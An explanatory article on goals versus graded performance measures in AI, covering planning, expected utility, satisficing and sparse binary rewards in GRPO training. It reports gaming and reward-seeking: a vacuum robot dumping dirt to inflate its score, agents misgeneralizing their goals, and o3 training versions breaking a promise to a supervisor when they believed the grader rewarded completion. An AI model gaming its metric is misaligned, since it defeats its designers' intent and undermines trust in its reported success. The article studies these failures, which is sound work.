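# Goals and performance measures: why yes-or-no goals are replaced by graded objectives, and what the replacement loses

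## What is the difference between a goal and a performance measure?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, such as a robot, a chess program, or a language model that edits files. A goal is a condition on the world that either holds or does not. A performance measure is a rule, outside the agent, that scores the sequence of events the agent's behaviour produces. People usually give a machine a goal, such as cleaning the floor, getting them to the station, or fixing a bug. Engineers usually build the machine with a graded objective instead, which assigns degrees of success so that any two outcomes can be compared. They do this because an agent that chooses under uncertainty, or learns from its own attempts, has to rank outcomes even when none of them is perfect.

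Replacing a goal with a score can involve two steps, which people often take together without noticing. Grading turns a yes-or-no goal into a matter of degree. Measuring replaces what someone meant with something a sensor or judge can record. Either step can happen without the other. A floor can be more or less clean even if nobody measures it, and a smoke alarm takes a measurement but gives only a yes-or-no result.

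### Goals as sets

The formal idea of a goal comes from planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a desired one. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, describe a goal in planning as dividing the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A goal is therefore a set of states with no ranking among them, and a plan works if it ends in any state in the set. For example, a taxi that reaches the station in fifteen minutes and one that takes fifty both achieve the goal "be at the station".

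Some goals concern the journey as well as the end of it. *Initial States and Goals*, a section of a standard AI textbook, distinguishes these:

- An achievement goal must be true in the final state. The parcel is on the doorstep.
- A maintenance goal must be true in every state the agent passes through. The delivery robot is never in the road. Safety requirements often take this form.
- A transient goal must be true at some point in the plan. The robot visits the depot on its way.

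For maintenance and transient goals, the set has to contain whole histories, because the final state alone does not show whether the robot was in the road ten minutes earlier.

The same textbook section also lists a "resource goal", such as minimising fuel. By the definition above, this is a graded objective, not a goal, because using less fuel is always better and no amount separates success from failure. The ordinary use of the word "goal" for both hides this difference.

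### The coarsest possible score

Any goal can take the form of a score. Let $G$ be the set of acceptable histories and give each history $h$ the number

$$u_G(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The values 1 and 0 are a convention. Wellman and Doyle observe that any two numbers will represent the preference, as long as the satisfying outcomes get the higher one. The journey goals can be scored the same way, by marking each moment 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The score for an achievement goal is the last mark. For a maintenance goal it is the lowest mark, so a single lapse makes the score 0. For a transient goal it is the highest mark.

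A yes-or-no goal can be rewritten as a performance measure with just two grades, and nothing is lost. Turning a measure such as "how clean is the floor?" into a goal does lose information, because someone has to pick a threshold, and all floors on the same side of it then count the same.

When outcomes are uncertain, an agent with a pure yes-or-no goal can still have a finely graded quantity to maximise. If an action leads into $G$ with probability $p$, its expected score is $1 \times p + 0 \times (1 - p) = p$, the probability of achieving the goal. Wellman and Doyle use the example of chess, where the value of a position halfway through the game is the chance of winning from there. But only the chance of success is graded, so two certain wins score the same however different they are. *A Logic of Relative Desire*, by Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, objects to goal conditions because they cannot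 express such degrees of satisfaction.

### Whose number is it?

Performance measures, utility functions and rewards differ in where they are located, though writers often treat them as interchangeable. All three are numbers that go up when things go well.

The designer chooses the performance measure. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's widely used AI textbook, defines it as an evaluation of the sequence of states that the environment goes through. The measure scores the environment and not the agent, because an agent scored on its own opinion of its success could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

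The utility function, where there is one, belongs to the agent. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected number:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome $o$ weighted by its probability given the action. Russell and Norvig describe the utility function as an internalisation of the performance measure. If the two agree, an agent that maximises expected utility also does as well as it can by the designer's measure, given what it knows. However, the mathematics does not guarantee that they agree.

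Reward is a number that a learning agent receives at each step or at the end of an attempt, and training pushes the agent to increase the total. The designer writes the rule that determines the reward. In Russell and Norvig's example, an automated taxi throws its passengers about and gets no tips. An external standard has to mark the missing tips as bad before the taxi can learn anything about its driving from them. Without that standard, they are only another observation. The standard has to stay fixed and out of the agent's reach, or the agent could adjust it to suit its behaviour.

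A designer may deliberately give an agent a reward that differs from the performance measure. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis separate the designer's goals from the agent's internal goals, which they identify with its rewards, and ask which rewards lead the agent to best achieve the designer's goals. They claim that a well-designed internal reward can improve the result when the agent has limited abilities. For instance, a designer might reward a cleaning robot for visiting unfamiliar rooms, even though she does not care about the visits themselves, because a robot that explores will later clean better.

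### The vacuum cleaner

Russell and Norvig's running example, a robot vacuum cleaner, shows how much depends on the choice of performance measure. The robot's world has two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

A designer might score a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A robot that maximises this plausible measure will clean up the dirt, dump it all on the floor and clean it up again until the shift ends. If the floor starts with 50 grams of dirt and each cycle takes ten minutes, the robot will score 2,400 grams, while one that cleaned the floor once and stopped would score 50.

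An alternative measure awards one point for each clean square at each time step. Dumping dirt then loses points at once and gains nothing later, so the trick no longer works. Russell and Norvig draw the general rule that a designer should measure what she wants in the environment, not how she thinks the agent should behave. Collecting dirt is a behaviour, and it looked like a reasonable thing to count because it usually leads to a clean floor.

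The better measure still leaves decisions to make. Take a very simple program: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square. Over a lifetime of 1,000 steps, with sensors that never err and squares that stay clean once cleaned, Russell and Norvig claim that no other program has a higher expected score. Starting on a dirty square with the other one dirty too, it collects 1,998 of a possible 2,000 points, if the count comes after each action. Then let the designer subtract one point for every move, to save electricity. The same program now ends with 1,000 points, because it goes on shuttling between two clean squares until its time runs out. A program that stopped after the second square would have 1,997. The robot's behaviour has not changed at all, and yet it has gone from the best available to a poor one. (This program also contains no utility function. It is a pair of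 rules, and it is only good or bad relative to a measure that somebody else holds.)

A performance measure also depends on how it adds up the points. A robot that does a mediocre job all day can get the same average cleanliness score as one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks. The householder may still prefer one of them. Russell and Norvig leave open which is better, and compare the question to choosing between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some live in plenty.

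### Grading and measuring

The vacuum cleaner makes it possible to pull the two steps apart.

| | The thing meant | Something recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes or no** | The floor is clean | The dirt sensor reads zero |
| **More or less** | How clean the floor is | Grams of dirt collected |

Grading an objective moves it down the table, and measuring it moves it across. The designer who began with "clean the floor" and ended with grams of dirt collected did both at once, going from the top left corner to the bottom right. The robot started dumping dirt because of the measuring, though she might have concluded that graded objectives make machines behave perversely. "How clean the floor is" is also graded, and it gives the robot no reason to dump anything.

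A yes-or-no measurement can go wrong in the same way, because it is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective. A sensor that detects dirt only on the robot's own square can read zero while the other square is filthy, and a sensor with tape over it will read zero everywhere.

In practice, it is hard to keep a measure in the left-hand column. In a textbook or a simulation, the designer can look up the true state of every square and award a point for each clean one. In a real flat, somebody has to find out which squares are clean, by camera or by inspection, and the score then depends on what they record. The floor-based measure is still much better than counting grams, because its record follows the state of the floor more closely and fooling a camera is harder than tipping out a dust bag. There are several competing accounts of why pursuing such a record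 pulls behaviour away from what the designer meant.

### What a trained agent ends up pursuing

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises the number it has, but this is often false for agents that learn. The "goal" of a trained agent could mean either the states its behaviour steers towards (its target states) or the metric used to judge it during training (its success metric). Training uses the metric to select which changes to keep in the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. After training, the policy may run without the metric. Training favours policies that happened to score well in the situations it contained, but it does not copy the metric into them.

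The standard demonstration uses a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin, so the designers had specified exactly what they wanted. In training, the coin usually lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still played skillfully, but it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this kind of failure as one in which an agent may still avoid obstacles competently but navigate to the wrong place.

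This agent pursued neither the goal, which was the coin, nor the metric, which was a reward for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) defines the condition formally. Let $R$ be the true reward and $R'$ some other reward. The agent behaves as a maximiser of $R'$ in both the training environments and the new ones, but a maximiser of $R$ would behave the same way only in the training environments. The definition refers only to behaviour, so $R'$ need not be stored anywhere inside the agent, and several candidates for $R'$ may fit equally well. For example, "reach the end" and "keep running right" would produce the same play on many levels.

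A second experiment is harder to explain as an agent seeking reward but mistaking where to find it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining reward for a correct sphere and losing reward for a wrong one. It learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When it met an "anti-expert" instead, its skill at following earned it heavily negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent could observe its past reward throughout, so if it had been steering by reward, it could have used that information to stop.

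Some trained systems come to track the metric, or at least their beliefs about it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. When the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model that does what its developers intend acts identically to one that does what the grader rewards. Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader would not reliably distinguish the two, because a well-meaning model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership favour different behaviour.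 In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and the leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late version of the model, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence that the late model's behaviour depended on what it had learned the grader would reward, and that this dependence grew during training. The evidence covers coding environments and models without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input rather than a fixed trait.

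The coin agent missed its designers' intention by ignoring the metric, and the late o3 version missed it by attending to the metric too closely. The usual remedy for the coin agent's failure is to widen the training set. If the designers scatter the coins, running to the end of the level no longer earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this works for a model that tracks its grader. If such a model predicts the grader correctly, it scores well in every new situation the designers add, so training has nothing to correct.

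## Why is a yes-or-no goal not enough for an agent that must choose?

A yes-or-no goal is enough for an agent that has found one plan and knows it will work. Most agents have several plans to choose from, and a bare goal, with no further information about what its owner prefers, leaves the choice open in four common situations:

- Several plans reach the goal. Some of a taxi's routes to the station are quicker, safer, more reliable or cheaper than others, as Russell and Norvig point out, and the goal cannot rank them.
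- Goals conflict. The passenger wants a fast ride and a safe one, and beyond a certain speed she can only have more of one by giving up some of the other. Two yes-or-no conditions contain no rate of exchange.
- No plan is certain to work. Roads close and engines fail, so the agent has to weigh how likely it is to reach each goal against how much that goal matters.
- The agent cannot do everything. A courier with nine parcels and time for six has to leave three behind, and "deliver all the parcels" comes out false whichever three he leaves.

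An agent with only a yes-or-no goal can still handle some uncertainty by maximising its probability of success. A taxi choosing between two routes shows where this is not enough.

### Two routes to the station

Suppose the back roads get the passenger to the station with probability 0.99 and take 60 minutes, while the motorway gets her there with probability 0.97 and takes 30 minutes. An agent that maximises the chance of arrival chooses the back roads. It would choose them even if they took six hours, because its calculation doesn't include time.

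To choose between the routes, the agent must weigh the chance of arriving against the travelling time. Let $V$ be the number of minutes the passenger would spend to reach the station rather than not reach it. If she loses the travelling time whether or not she arrives, the back roads are worth $0.99V - 60$ to her and the motorway $0.97V - 30$. These are equal when $0.02V = 30$, which gives $V = 1,500$ minutes, so the back roads are better only if reaching the station is worth more than 25 hours of her time. That could be true if she is catching the last ship home, but probably not if she is meeting a friend for lunch. An agent whose only goal is to reach the station would take the back roads in both cases, because they give the higher chance of arriving.

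Adding a deadline to the goal doesn't help much. If the goal is "be at the station within 45 minutes", the back roads score 0 and the motorway 0.97, so the agent sensibly takes the motorway. But arriving in 46 minutes then counts as being as bad as never arriving, and arriving in 44 minutes counts as no worse than arriving in 5. If the deadline is 90 minutes, the agent takes the back roads again.

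Another repair is to maximize the probability of reaching the goal and use time only to break ties. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, give the example of someone who wants to cross a river. There is a bridge 10,000 metres upstream. She can also swim from any nearer point, but with each move the current has a 20% chance of carrying her one position closer to a waterfall, where she will drown. The further she walks before swimming, the safer she is. The planner sends her all the way to the bridge, because only the bridge gets her across with probability 1, even if a shorter walk would be very nearly as safe. Freire and Delgado prove that for any increase in expected cost, however large, and any gain in the probability of reaching the goal, however small, there is a case in which this kind of planner accepts the increase to get the gain.

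They propose to score each history by a utility for its cost, which falls as the cost rises, plus a fixed bonus $K$ if it reaches the goal:

$$U = u(\text{cost}) + K \cdot [\text{goal reached}].$$

If $K$ is larger than the whole range of $u$, every history that reaches the goal outranks every history that does not, whatever their costs. But the agent no longer accepts any cost for a slightly better chance of reaching the goal. Freire and Delgado compare a plan that succeeds with probability 0.90 at an expected cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The tie-breaking planner always chooses the first plan. Under their utility, the designer can guarantee the same choice by making $K$ more than 89 times the range of $u$, but with a smaller $K$ the agent can choose the second plan. So an agent can prefer any success to any failure without maximising its chance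 of success, because its ranking of outcomes does not settle how it should rank gambles between them.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what has to be true of an agent's preferences between gambles for a single number per outcome to represent them. A gamble (or lottery) is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. Their conditions, or axioms, are usually stated as four:

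- Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C, with a positive chance of each, is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability $p$, otherwise C" to "B with probability $p$, otherwise C", for any C and any $p$ above zero.

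If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and the size of its unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

These utilities come from the agent's own choices. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) describes the usual procedure. The utility of an outcome is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Suppose the passenger's best outcome is arriving in 30 minutes and her worst is not arriving. If she is indifferent between arriving in 60 minutes for certain and a gamble with a 0.95 chance of arriving in 30, then arriving in 60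 minutes has a utility of 0.95. The back roads score $0.99 \times 0.95$, or about 0.94, and the motorway scores 0.97. If she had been indifferent at 0.985 instead, the back roads would have scored about 0.975, more than the motorway.

The theorem allows a rational agent to have a yes-or-no goal. An agent that gives every successful outcome a utility of 1 and every failure 0 satisfies all four axioms, so the taxi that takes the back roads for six hours is rational by this standard. Haddawy and Hanks (1998) show in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* that maximising the probability of the goal and maximising expected utility are guaranteed to agree only when the utility function has two values, one for outcomes that meet the goal and one for those that don't. The argument for more grades therefore depends on the preferences of the person the agent works for. If she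 cares whether the ride takes 30 minutes or 60, a two-valued utility function misrepresents her preferences.

The theorem does rule out the tie-breaking agent. This agent prefers a certain arrival in 30 minutes to a certain arrival in 60, and prefers either to not arriving. Continuity requires some gamble between a 30-minute arrival and no arrival to be exactly as good as the certain 60-minute arrival. But the agent compares probabilities of arrival first, so it prefers the certain arrival to any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, and no single number per outcome can represent its preferences.

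For an agent that does satisfy the axioms, the obligation is only to be consistent across gambles. It can value anything at all, and nothing in the axioms fixes how many minutes an arrival is worth. Nor does it have to store or compute any utilities. As Russell and Norvig put it, a rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function, and the two-rule vacuum program can do that. (Expressing a goal as a reward paid out step by step is a further demand, and some goals cannot meet it.)

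An agent can also reject the axioms. Transitivity has a strong defence, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with. Completeness is harder to defend, since a person may have no view on how many minutes of delay equal a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, acknowledge the many experiments in which people's choices depart from the expected utility model. These results count against the theorem as a description of people, but have less force against it as a standard for a machine, because the designer can choose how the machine handles gambles.

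### How planning research graded its goals

Planning researchers had built their programs around goals, and some of them wanted to know what a person's stated goal implies about her preferences. Wellman and Doyle argue that she need not prefer every outcome that meets the goal to every outcome that does not. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get them quickly or slowly, get many or few, slip on a peel on the way, or win the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for it than many outcomes without them.

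They suggest that a goal is a preference with everything else held equal. Describe each outcome by whether it meets the goal $g$ and by everything else about it, $w$. Then $g$ is a goal if

$$(g, w) \succsim (\neg g, w) \quad \text{for every } w,$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as" and the comparison covers every $w$ for which both outcomes are possible. Having bananas beats not having them when the lottery, the peel and the time taken are the same in both cases.

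Goals give only a partial ranking of outcomes. They can rank two outcomes only if everything outside the goals is identical and one outcome meets every goal the other meets. Delivering parcels A and B is better than delivering A alone, as long as the trip is otherwise the same. But the goals don't determine whether delivering A alone is better than delivering B alone, or whether arriving in 30 minutes is better than arriving in 60. Wellman and Doyle take this incompleteness as a formal demonstration that goals cannot be the only basis for rational action.

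Planners often split a compound goal into parts and pursue each part as its own goal. This is risky under Wellman and Doyle's definition, because a part of something desirable need not be desirable. Someone who wants the gas on and the burner lit does not want the gas on by itself. Whether a condition counts as a goal can also depend on how the designer describes the situation. In their example, wearing a raincoat is good in the rain and bad otherwise, so neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal with everything else equal. The designer would come closer to what the person wants by describing the condition as "being dry".

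Most planning programs kept using yes-or-no goals anyway. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed the 1992, 1994 and 1996 proceedings of a planning conference and found 67 papers that reported a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal held at the end and failed otherwise. Such a planner cannot handle the request "bring me these three books from the library, and if one is out, bring the other two anyway". If one book is out on loan, every plan fails, so fetching the other two counts as no better than staying at home.

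Haddawy and Hanks extended goals to cover such cases. A goal could be partly satisfied. For example, delivering three tons of rocks to a depot is better than delivering two, though anything under two is useless. A goal could also have a deadline that the agent may miss with some loss of value, and the agent could weigh success against the fuel it used. *Utility-Directed Planning* describes a planner that represents each goal by a condition, a coefficient for its value, and a decay function that stays at 1 until the deadline and then falls. If arriving at the station is worth 10 until minute 30, and that value then falls steadily to zero at minute 90, arriving at minute 60 is worth 5.

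Haddawy and Hanks could have dropped goals altogether and given the planner an arbitrary utility function. They explain that a planner can work backwards from a goal. To be at the station, the taxi must drive there, and to drive there, it needs fuel. A planner that has only a black box for comparing finished outcomes must build two complete plans, generate every outcome of each, compare them, discard the worse plan and start again. The comparison doesn't show how to repair the worse plan. So they kept the goal as a visible part of the utility function and attached the grades to it.

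The courier with too many parcels faces a problem that researchers call over-subscription or partial satisfaction planning. Benton (2012), in *Partial Satisfaction Planning*, notes that in many real problems the best plan may meet only some of the goals, or miss some deadlines, for instance because the goals contradict one another. The patent application *Method for solving model-based planning with goal utility dependencies* gives the usual objective as the total utility of the goals achieved minus the total cost of the actions. Under this objective, the courier doesn't deliver a parcel worth 8 if delivering it costs 9, even if there's time.

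According to the same application, the utility of achieving several goals together is often not the sum of their separate utilities. If two parcels contain the two halves of a bed frame, delivering only one is worth almost nothing. Grading solves the courier's problem only if somebody can supply the values, and in the worst case the designer has to value every possible set of deliveries, which for nine parcels means 512 numbers instead of nine.

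### A goal with an unknown threshold

In one sense, a graded objective is a yes-or-no goal with some information missing. Castagnoli and Li Calzi prove that maximising a bounded utility function is equivalent to maximising the probability of meeting a target when the agent is unsure what the target is.

The proof is short. Let $X$ be the uncertain result of an action, such as an amount of money, with distribution $F$. Let $U$ be a utility function that never falls as the result improves, has a lowest and a highest value, and satisfies a mild continuity condition. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so rescale $U$ to run from 0 to 1. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 in this way has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at or below each value. There is therefore a random threshold $T$, independent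 of $X$, for which $U(x) = \Pr(T \le x)$. Substituting this into the formula for expected utility gives

$$E[U(X)] = \int U(x)\,dF(x) = \int \Pr(T \le x)\,dF(x) = \Pr(X \ge T).$$

The left-hand side is the expected utility of the action and the right-hand side is its chance of meeting the threshold.

Suppose the passenger is catching a train and has forgotten when it leaves. She thinks any time between 20 and 100 minutes from now is equally likely. If she arrives after 30 minutes, her chance of catching it is 70/80, or 0.875, and after 60 minutes it is 40/80, or 0.5. The motorway gets her onto the train with probability $0.97 \times 0.875$, about 0.85, and the back roads with probability $0.99 \times 0.5$, about 0.50. Her goal of catching the train is yes-or-no, but she chooses exactly as if each minute after the twentieth reduced her utility by 1/80 of a unit. If she remembered that the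 train left in 45 minutes, her chance of catching it would instead drop from 1 to 0 at that time, and her goal would again be "be there within 45 minutes".

Bordley and LiCalzi extend the result to the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities. They conclude that if an agent obeys those axioms, no one can tell from its behaviour whether it is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They see practical advantages in talking about targets, because people in organisations already set and monitor them. A manager who cannot say how many units of utility a sale is worth may be able to say how likely it is to satisfy the customer.

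Despite the equivalence, an agent can have a graded preference without having a real threshold. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three readings of $T$: what the agent could get by walking away from the decision, a minimum it needs but does not know exactly, or a standard of what someone in its position can fairly expect. They admit that none of these fully convinces them. A passenger who hates sitting in taxis prefers a 30-minute ride to a 60-minute one because the extra half hour is unpleasant, not because she has a deadline she is unsure of. In her case, "the probability that 60 minutes is good enough" is only another name for her utility.

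The equivalence also requires the threshold to be independent of the result. If a storm delays both the taxi and the train, a late arrival is less damaging than the passenger's table of probabilities suggests, and no single utility for arrival time will reproduce the right choices. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target return rises with inflation. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, therefore treat expected utility as the special case of target-seeking in which the target and the options are independent. The equivalence can also fail when an outcome has several attributes, such as time, cost and comfort. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* reports that such utility functions cannot always be written as a probability of meeting targets, though some well-known classes of them can.

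Within those limits, the result makes graded objectives look less different from yes-or-no goals. Someone who uses a graded objective may want the same thing as someone who sets a yes-or-no goal, but be less sure how good an outcome must be to count as success.

### Simon and the cost of ranking everything

All of this assumes that the agent is able to compare its options. The classical theory of choice requires a decision-maker to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all of them consistently, and know the probabilities. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist and later one of the founders of AI, wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was a complete lack of evidence that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed that they often use pay-offs with just two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory.

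Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, and Simon anticipates the objection that any rational seller would prefer the larger one. He replies that the seller may never have both offers at once. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, a yes-or-no test is just what he needs. Simon adds that a two-valued pay-off may reasonably approximate a graded one if extra money matters much less once the seller has enough.

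A yes-or-no goal can greatly reduce the search an agent has to do. A chess player can look for clearly won positions and then for a move that leads to one of them whatever the opponent does, without putting a value on the positions in between. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. When he tried this procedure on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The player can stop after finding a winning move, because more information could not improve on a pay-off of 1.

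This is a strong argument for using yes-or-no tests while searching. It does less to show that the objective itself is yes-or-no, because someone still has to set the threshold. Simon himself asks what a rational process for determining the acceptance price would be. Suppose offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $30,000, and waiting for each new one costs $500. If the seller's acceptance price is $r$ thousand dollars, one more offer will improve on it by an average of $(30 - r)^2/40$ thousand. Waiting is worthwhile until that average falls to 0.5, which happens when the acceptance price is about $25,500. The seller should therefore accept the first offer above that price. He could not have worked out this yes-or-no rule without treating $25,000 as better than $16,000.

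Simon's procedure can also fail when outcomes are uncertain. It searches for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and he notes that there may be none. Neither of the taxi's routes qualifies, since each can fail. The agent could instead accept any route with at least a 0.95 chance of arriving within 45 minutes, and so take the motorway. That is still satisficing (accepting the first option that is good enough), but the test now depends on two graded quantities, a probability and a time, and someone has to decide how much of one to give up for more of the other.

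Wellman and Doyle reply to Simon by accepting utility as the account of an agent's objectives and putting the limits on computation into the procedure by which it decides. They concede much to him about procedure. A goal identifies which features of the world a planner should attend to and provides a test for when to stop that the planner can apply on the spot, whereas working with full utility functions appears to take a lot of computation. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* similarly holds that expected value is the right tool for evaluating plans, but that a realistic agent cannot aim to find the optimal one.

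### Bratman and the value of a settled intention

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman developed a different objection, which concerns what happens after a decision. He set it out most fully in a 1987 book on intentions and plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design for an artificial agent. They point out that the world changes while an agent calculates expected utilities, so an agent that recalculated at every moment might still be comparing routes when its train left.

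In their design, the agent commits itself to a plan, and the plan then limits what it has to think about. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting, for example, thinks about how to get there and ignores options that would stop her from getting there, rather than weighing up everything she could do with that hour. In the agent, a component called the compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans before the agent spends any effort on comparing them. The filter is only worthwhile if checking for conflicts takes less effort than deliberating.

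A commitment that nothing could undo would be dangerous, so an override mechanism runs alongside the filter and sets the conditions under which the agent reconsiders a decision. A taxi committed to the motorway could ignore small variations in traffic but reconsider if it heard that the road had closed. If the mechanism is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly and the plan saves no deliberation, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent keeps following a plan that no longer works, such as driving towards the closed road.

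Bratman and his co-authors accept that such an agent will sometimes get an individual decision wrong by discarding an option without thinking about it, when thinking would have led it to change its plan. A perfect maximiser of expected utility would never do this, but it would need unlimited computation that takes no time.

Wellman and Doyle point out that a goal in a planning system expresses both a desire and a commitment to pursue it, though their own definition covers only the desire. A ranking of outcomes doesn't include that commitment. If a utility function replaces the taxi's goal, it ranks the possible arrivals, but the agent must still work out when to stop comparing them. An engineer who wants the agent to settle on one has to add the commitment in some other way.

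The agent still needs grades despite this objection. In Bratman and colleagues' design, the options that survive the filter go to a deliberation process that weighs them against one another. The taxi had to choose the motorway before it could commit to it, and the goal "be at the station" did not determine which route to choose. The override mechanism also needs grades, because how large a delay should make the taxi reconsider depends on how much the passenger minds being late and how much time the taxi loses by reconsidering.

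## What goes wrong when success is scored only pass or fail?

The taxi choosing between two routes had a description of each, and needed grades only to compare them. An agent that learns from its own attempts may have only the scores it has received so far. If those scores are all zero, the agent can't tell from them how to improve.

AI companies use pass-or-fail scores to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write code. A verifier, the program or model that checks the answer, scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers call a reward sparse when it is almost always zero.

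### Eight attempts, eight zeros

A common training method of this kind is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. It works in four steps:

1. The model makes $G$ separate attempts at one problem, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result, $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, is the attempt's advantage.
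4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, the average and every advantage are 0, so the model doesn't change. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) calls this gradient starvation. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the model.

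If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1% and eight attempts, that is $0.99^8$, or about 92%. The model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed, so it also learns nothing from problems it always solves.

| Success rate per attempt | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group |
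|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | about 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | about 0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | about 0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | about 0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they change the model. Some versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For those versions, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that a group with $k$ successes in $G$ attempts moves the model by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With eight attempts, this factor is 0.33 for one success, 0.5 for four, and 0 for none or eight. Training therefore changes the model most on problems that it solves about half the time.

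Silent groups are common on difficult material. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that a model almost never solves the "dead zone". On its hard problem set, ordinary GRPO solved about 35% of the problems with sixteen attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared saved versions of models from different points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This correlation doesn't show how much silent groups hurt training, because a weaker model fails more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

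Making more attempts helps only slowly when successes are rare. At a 1% success rate, the model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% it needs 693.

When every attempt in a group gets the same score, training gets no signal, because the reward has only two values and the group's average is subtracted from it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* removes only the subtraction. It gives every correct attempt an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1, regardless of the other attempts. If all eight attempts in a group fail, training then shifts probability from those eight answers to others. The paper proves that, in expectation, these all-fail groups raise $1-(1-p)^G$, the chance that at least one attempt in $G$ succeeds. So training can make some use of unanimous failure without graded scores. But identical penalties don't distinguish an attempt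 that went wrong only in its last line from one that was nonsense throughout.

### Paying for progress

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. Researchers call this reward shaping, and it can change what the agent learns to do.

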